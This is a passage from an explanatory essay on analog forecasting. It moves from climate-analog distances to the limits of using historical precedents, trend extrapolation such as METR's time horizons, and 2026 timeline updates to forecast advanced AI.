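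High sigma levels also depend on the bell curve being accurate far from the average, where there are few or no observations. Mahony and Cannon had hundreds of simulated years for each climate model but still considered levels above 3 (about one year in 370) beyond what such samples could support. A level of 5 is best read as "very far away", not as an exact probability.

Mahony and colleagues applied the measure to projections of North America's climate at the end of this century. Under moderate emissions, 7 percent of the continent's area would have a climate with no present counterpart, and under high emissions 40 percent would. The largest of these areas were along the warm southern edge of the continent and in the western Arctic. New climates also appeared at low elevations in 80 percent of ecological regions under moderate emissions and 99 percent under high emissions. Low ground is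 usually the warmest in its surroundings, which may be why its future climate is harder to find elsewhere.

A low sigma level means a close match only on the variables in the calculation. Northern towns may get the temperature and rainfall of places far to the south, but their summer days will still be longer and their soils different. The right variables depend on the question. *Climate analogs can catalyze cross-regional dialogs for US specialty crop adaptation* matched counties once by temperature and precipitation, and once by features chosen for growers, such as the length of the frost-free season and the hours of winter chill.

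### What to do when the match is too far

The simplest response is to widen the forecast range. In the invented river table, a forecaster whose nearest case is at a distance of 1.2 should expect an error of about 0.9 meters, not the 0.3 meters typical of close matches. If no past forecast was made at that distance, the forecaster has to base the range on a defensible value of K or on judgment, and the range should extend beyond the highest level on record. Climatology may be no safer here, because it averages the same past cases.

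A forecaster who needs less precision can use a more distant past case. If an error of Δ is acceptable, the bound allows a distance of up to Δ/K. With K = 0.02 meters per millimeter, a forecaster who needs the peak to within 0.2 meters can use storms that differ by up to 10 mm of rain, and one who can accept an error of 1 meter can use storms that differ by up to 50 mm. Accepting a larger error only allows for differences in the recorded features, so unrecorded ones, such as soaked soil or a new suburb, could still spoil the forecast.

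A causal model can deal with those two problems if it includes the processes responsible. Even if the river has never flooded with the new suburb in place, a hydrologist can calculate the suburb's runoff from how pavement has affected runoff in other towns. The forecaster should test such a model on withheld extreme cases, as researchers did when they removed strong cyclones from an AI weather model's training data.

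If none of this works, the forecaster can decline to give a number. Meyer and Pebesma recommend leaving places outside the area of applicability blank on the map. They also suggest using the dissimilarity index to choose where to sample next, since a few measurements from an unfamiliar environment can bring it inside that area.

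## Is any past situation close enough to forecast unprecedented AI developments?

Nobody has yet seen AI take over most of the work that people do, so forecasters who want a precedent have to look at other kinds of change, which is a loose form of analog forecasting. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson compared past shifts to faster economic growth to forecast when the next might come, and mentioned computers that replace most human labor as one possible cause. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected sudden jumps in technologies from ships to explosives, to judge whether progress in AI might also jump. Other people compare AI with a single technology, often electricity.

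| | Hanson | AI Impacts | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | World output since 2 million BC | Records of technological performance | One technology |
| Number of cases | Three or four periods of growth | 38 trends | One |
| Features matched | Growth within each period and the speed-up between periods | None, beyond being a technological trend | Usually wide usefulness and the need to reorganize work |
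| Outcome forecast | Speed and date of the next period | Chance of a sudden jump | Decades before large economic effects |

The electricity comparison is the weakest. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and AI may also require firms to reorganize. But we cannot tell from a single case whether the delay was caused by reorganization or by something else, such as the cost of building power stations. We also cannot tell how much such delays vary.

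### Three periods of growth

Hanson's preferred version of his model divides 54 estimates of world output into three periods. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming therefore grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson took a third ratio from the maximum size of animal brains, which had doubled every 34 million years. The hunters' economy grew about 150 times as fast as that, though he noted that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

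Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next period. No economy has grown that fast, but Hanson based the forecast on how much growth sped up between past periods, not on the growth rates themselves. This assumes that the speed-up does not depend on how fast the economy is already growing.

Someone in the farming era who expected the next speed-up to match the one from brains to hunters would have forecast a doubling time of 6.0 years for the next period. Using the speed-up from hunting to farming would have given 3.7 years. Both are close to the fitted value of 6.3 years. But Hanson chose this description of history after seeing all of it, and a sum of four exponential curves fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7 percent. In the four-curve version, the speed-up from hunting to farming gives a next doubling time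 of about three years, but the fitted value was 58 years. That version's forecasts of the doubling time in the coming period range from 0.05 to 4 years.

Three ratios cannot support the precision Hanson claimed for the preferred result, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Even if the next ratio comes from the same distribution as those three, it has a 50 percent chance of falling outside their range, because it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four.

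The date of the next transition is even more uncertain. If the industrial period lasted through as much growth as an earlier one, the preferred version put its end in 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two had already passed. Another way of measuring growth gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson also refitted both versions to data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industry 40 years too late. Industry was well established by 1900, so this tests only whether the models could follow a transition that had already begun, not whether they could have foreseen one.

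Economists also disagree about what the past cases are. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, not by constant percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) had dated increases in these amounts to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A forecaster who accepted this account would have three recent transitions to compare with AI, none of them the start of farming. But productivity is only one part of total output, so this account of productivity and a different account of total output could both be right.

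### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a quantity has risen by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, a century of progress has arrived 95 years early. Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 contained a clear jump of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The two AI trends in the collection, image recognition from 2010 to 2012 and chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, contained no jump of more than ten years.

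These frequencies are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It described the results as a loose upper bound. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating.

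A forecaster who applies these results to AI must also choose whether to count jumps per year or per data point. On average, a trend had 0.001 clear jumps of more than a century per year, which implies a 1 percent chance in a decade. But 1.4 percent of new data points were jumps of this kind, so if researchers publish 50 new data points for some AI measure in a decade, the chance is about 50 percent. Nothing in the library shows which unit is right.

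Years are also an awkward unit for measuring jumps in a fast-moving field. Some measures of AI ability double about every four months. On those measures, a tenfold improvement overnight would count as a jump of only 13 months, too small for AI Impacts to record, although it might matter a great deal to society. A ten-year jump would require a billionfold improvement.

### What twenty transitions could provide

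Suppose historians assembled a better library of 20 independent, well-documented transitions and scaled every feature from 0 to 1. The earlier formula for the distance to the k-th nearest analog, (k/M)^(1/D), then gives these rough distances.

| Relevant dimensions | Nearest case | Fifth-nearest case | Cases needed for a match within 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 20 |
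| 5 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3.2 million |

In ten dimensions, the nearest case differs from the new one by about three-quarters of the full range. The fifth-nearest is only 17 percent farther away, so small changes in how historians weigh the features would reverse the order. One historian may therefore reasonably prefer nuclear weapons as a precedent while another prefers the printing press.

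Even these distances are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Advanced AI could lie outside the range of all 20 old cases on the features that matter most, such as whether the technology can improve itself. Even a close match could still forecast poorly, because the distance doesn't account for omitted features or changed rules.

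Waiting for a better match will not help. Kac's lemma gives the average time a system takes to return close to an earlier state, but it applies only to stationary systems, and the history of technology is not stationary. Each transition permanently changes the population, knowledge and equipment with which the next one starts, so the early industrial economy may never recur.

Hanson's method partly avoids this problem. Growth rates have changed enormously, but he assumed that the speed-ups between periods all come from the same distribution. This resembles subtracting the mean from a time series whose level has shifted, since the changes may repeat even though the raw values never do. The assumption is reasonable to try, but three speed-ups are far too few to test it.

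### The argument over the outside view

Forecasters who take the outside view set aside the details of a case and ask how similar cases turned out, while those who take the inside view work from the details. In his paper, Hanson defends historical comparison against the complaint that doubling times of a few weeks are absurd. He points out that correct forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. A forecaster who considers only the growth of the past few decades will rule out changes of a kind that has already occurred at least twice.

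In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote several of the AI forecasts described below, criticized how people use the term "outside view". He quoted someone who argued that the outside view is necessary because nobody has seen the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities. Kokotajlo replied that this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many such arrivals. He listed other practices that benefit from the term's good reputation, including deference to experts, intuitive corrections for bias, and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved statistics on similar cases. He did not object to such statistics or to extrapolating trends, but he wanted people to name the method they were using.

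Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made a related criticism, which Kokotajlo added to the post. He argued that people sometimes call an analogy a "reference class", when a true reference class needs more cases and a much closer resemblance. By that standard, Hanson has too few cases. AI Impacts has more, but trends in ship size or superconductors bear little obvious resemblance to trends in AI.

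One reviewer replied that the outside view had often improved their own judgments, and that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term. Another reader defended a broad distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that "outside view" made Hanson's growth model sound better supported than it was. The reviewer's milder advice was to say more precisely what one means. Kokotajlo found this very sensible but still preferred his own advice.

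Much of this dispute is about a word. Both sides would use a large set of close matches if one existed, but they disagree about how far a few loose matches should move a forecast. The partial adjustment suggested for matched software projects would give a weak analogy some influence. But the size of that adjustment depends on a correlation that nobody can estimate from three transitions, so forecasters would have to use their judgment.

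### A narrower question

Historical comparison is easier to defend when the question is narrow, because only one or two features may matter. For 20 cases in one dimension, the nearest distance in the table above is 0.05. The forecaster still has to know which features matter, and 20 outcomes are too few to pick them reliably from a long list of candidates. The successful forecasts of influenza and armed conflict mostly avoided this problem by matching past values of the same quantity they predicted.

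A few measures of AI progress have records usable for forecasting. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against length. The horizons of the best models have grown exponentially. Extending that trend amounts to copying the latest growth factor to the next period of the same length.

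*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a test of this kind of forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours.

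In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results, from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the persistence forecast was too low by a factor of eight, the long-run trend by a factor of two and Cotra's median by a factor of 1.7. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed, but extrapolating clearly beat assuming nothing would change.

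The growth rate is also better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. For one model in February, METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the old suite had few tasks that long. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less.

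Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the usual assumption that equal multiples are equally hard steps held fairly well, which is reassuring for extrapolation at today's task lengths. But difficulty could also level off or rise sharply among tasks longer than any in the suite.

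Small errors in the growth rate also compound. Doubling every four months instead of every six gives a result twice as large after one year and 32 times as large after five. Growth may also slow. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. Data from the rise alone cannot show whether or when the curve will level off.

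### From task length to wider effects

Forecasts of jobs, economic growth or scientific progress need a second step, from the measured quantity to the outcome of interest, and there are hardly any past cases to base that step on. According to METR's own guidance, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's job, partly because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and its human experts lack the background that an employee brings to familiar work.

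The November update included tasks that require more judgment. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by models' benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, the real-world horizons would lag by only about 20 months. Naam argues that the real-world horizons are growing much more slowly, in which case the lag would keep lengthening.

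Progress in one field may still provide analogs for progress in another. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters could then match a field where AI arrives late with one where it arrived early, as researchers matched a country's COVID-19 curve with curves from countries hit sooner. This would work best when both fields have the same kind of checkable tasks. Where success is slow or hard to judge, a different process may limit progress.

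Even forecasters who rely on the METR trend have trouble with the second step. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, used time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the method serviceable but listed "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. They switched to a method based on how much AI already speeds up programmers, a quantity that is closer to the outcome but has a shorter record.

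### How forecasts moved in 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nevertheless moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update shortened the group's forecasts slightly further.

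A much larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the gain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large speed-up by then was less than 4 percent. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

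One of Lifland and colleagues' methods closely resembles a model-analog search. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and looked at what happened next. The median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the speedup in many of the first matches had grown faster than in the real world. A second past value helped for the same reason it helps in delay embedding. But a model-analog forecast depends on the accuracy of its simulation, and recent events had just differed from what this simulation predicted. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no strong conclusion.

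Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods use the same few months of data, much of it from one company. Naam adds that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report.

Forecasters who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate, but their records cover only short periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The predictions were mainly about AI capabilities, and people who forecast those well may be no better at forecasting when AI will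 replace whole professions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other people who moved their dates forward after METR's report, as well as many skeptics.

What happens by the end of 2027 will test these forecasts unevenly. If AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything by then, anyone who gave that almost no chance will have been badly wrong. If it does not, forecasts of 35 to 65 percent will have been only moderately wrong, because they gave it roughly even odds.
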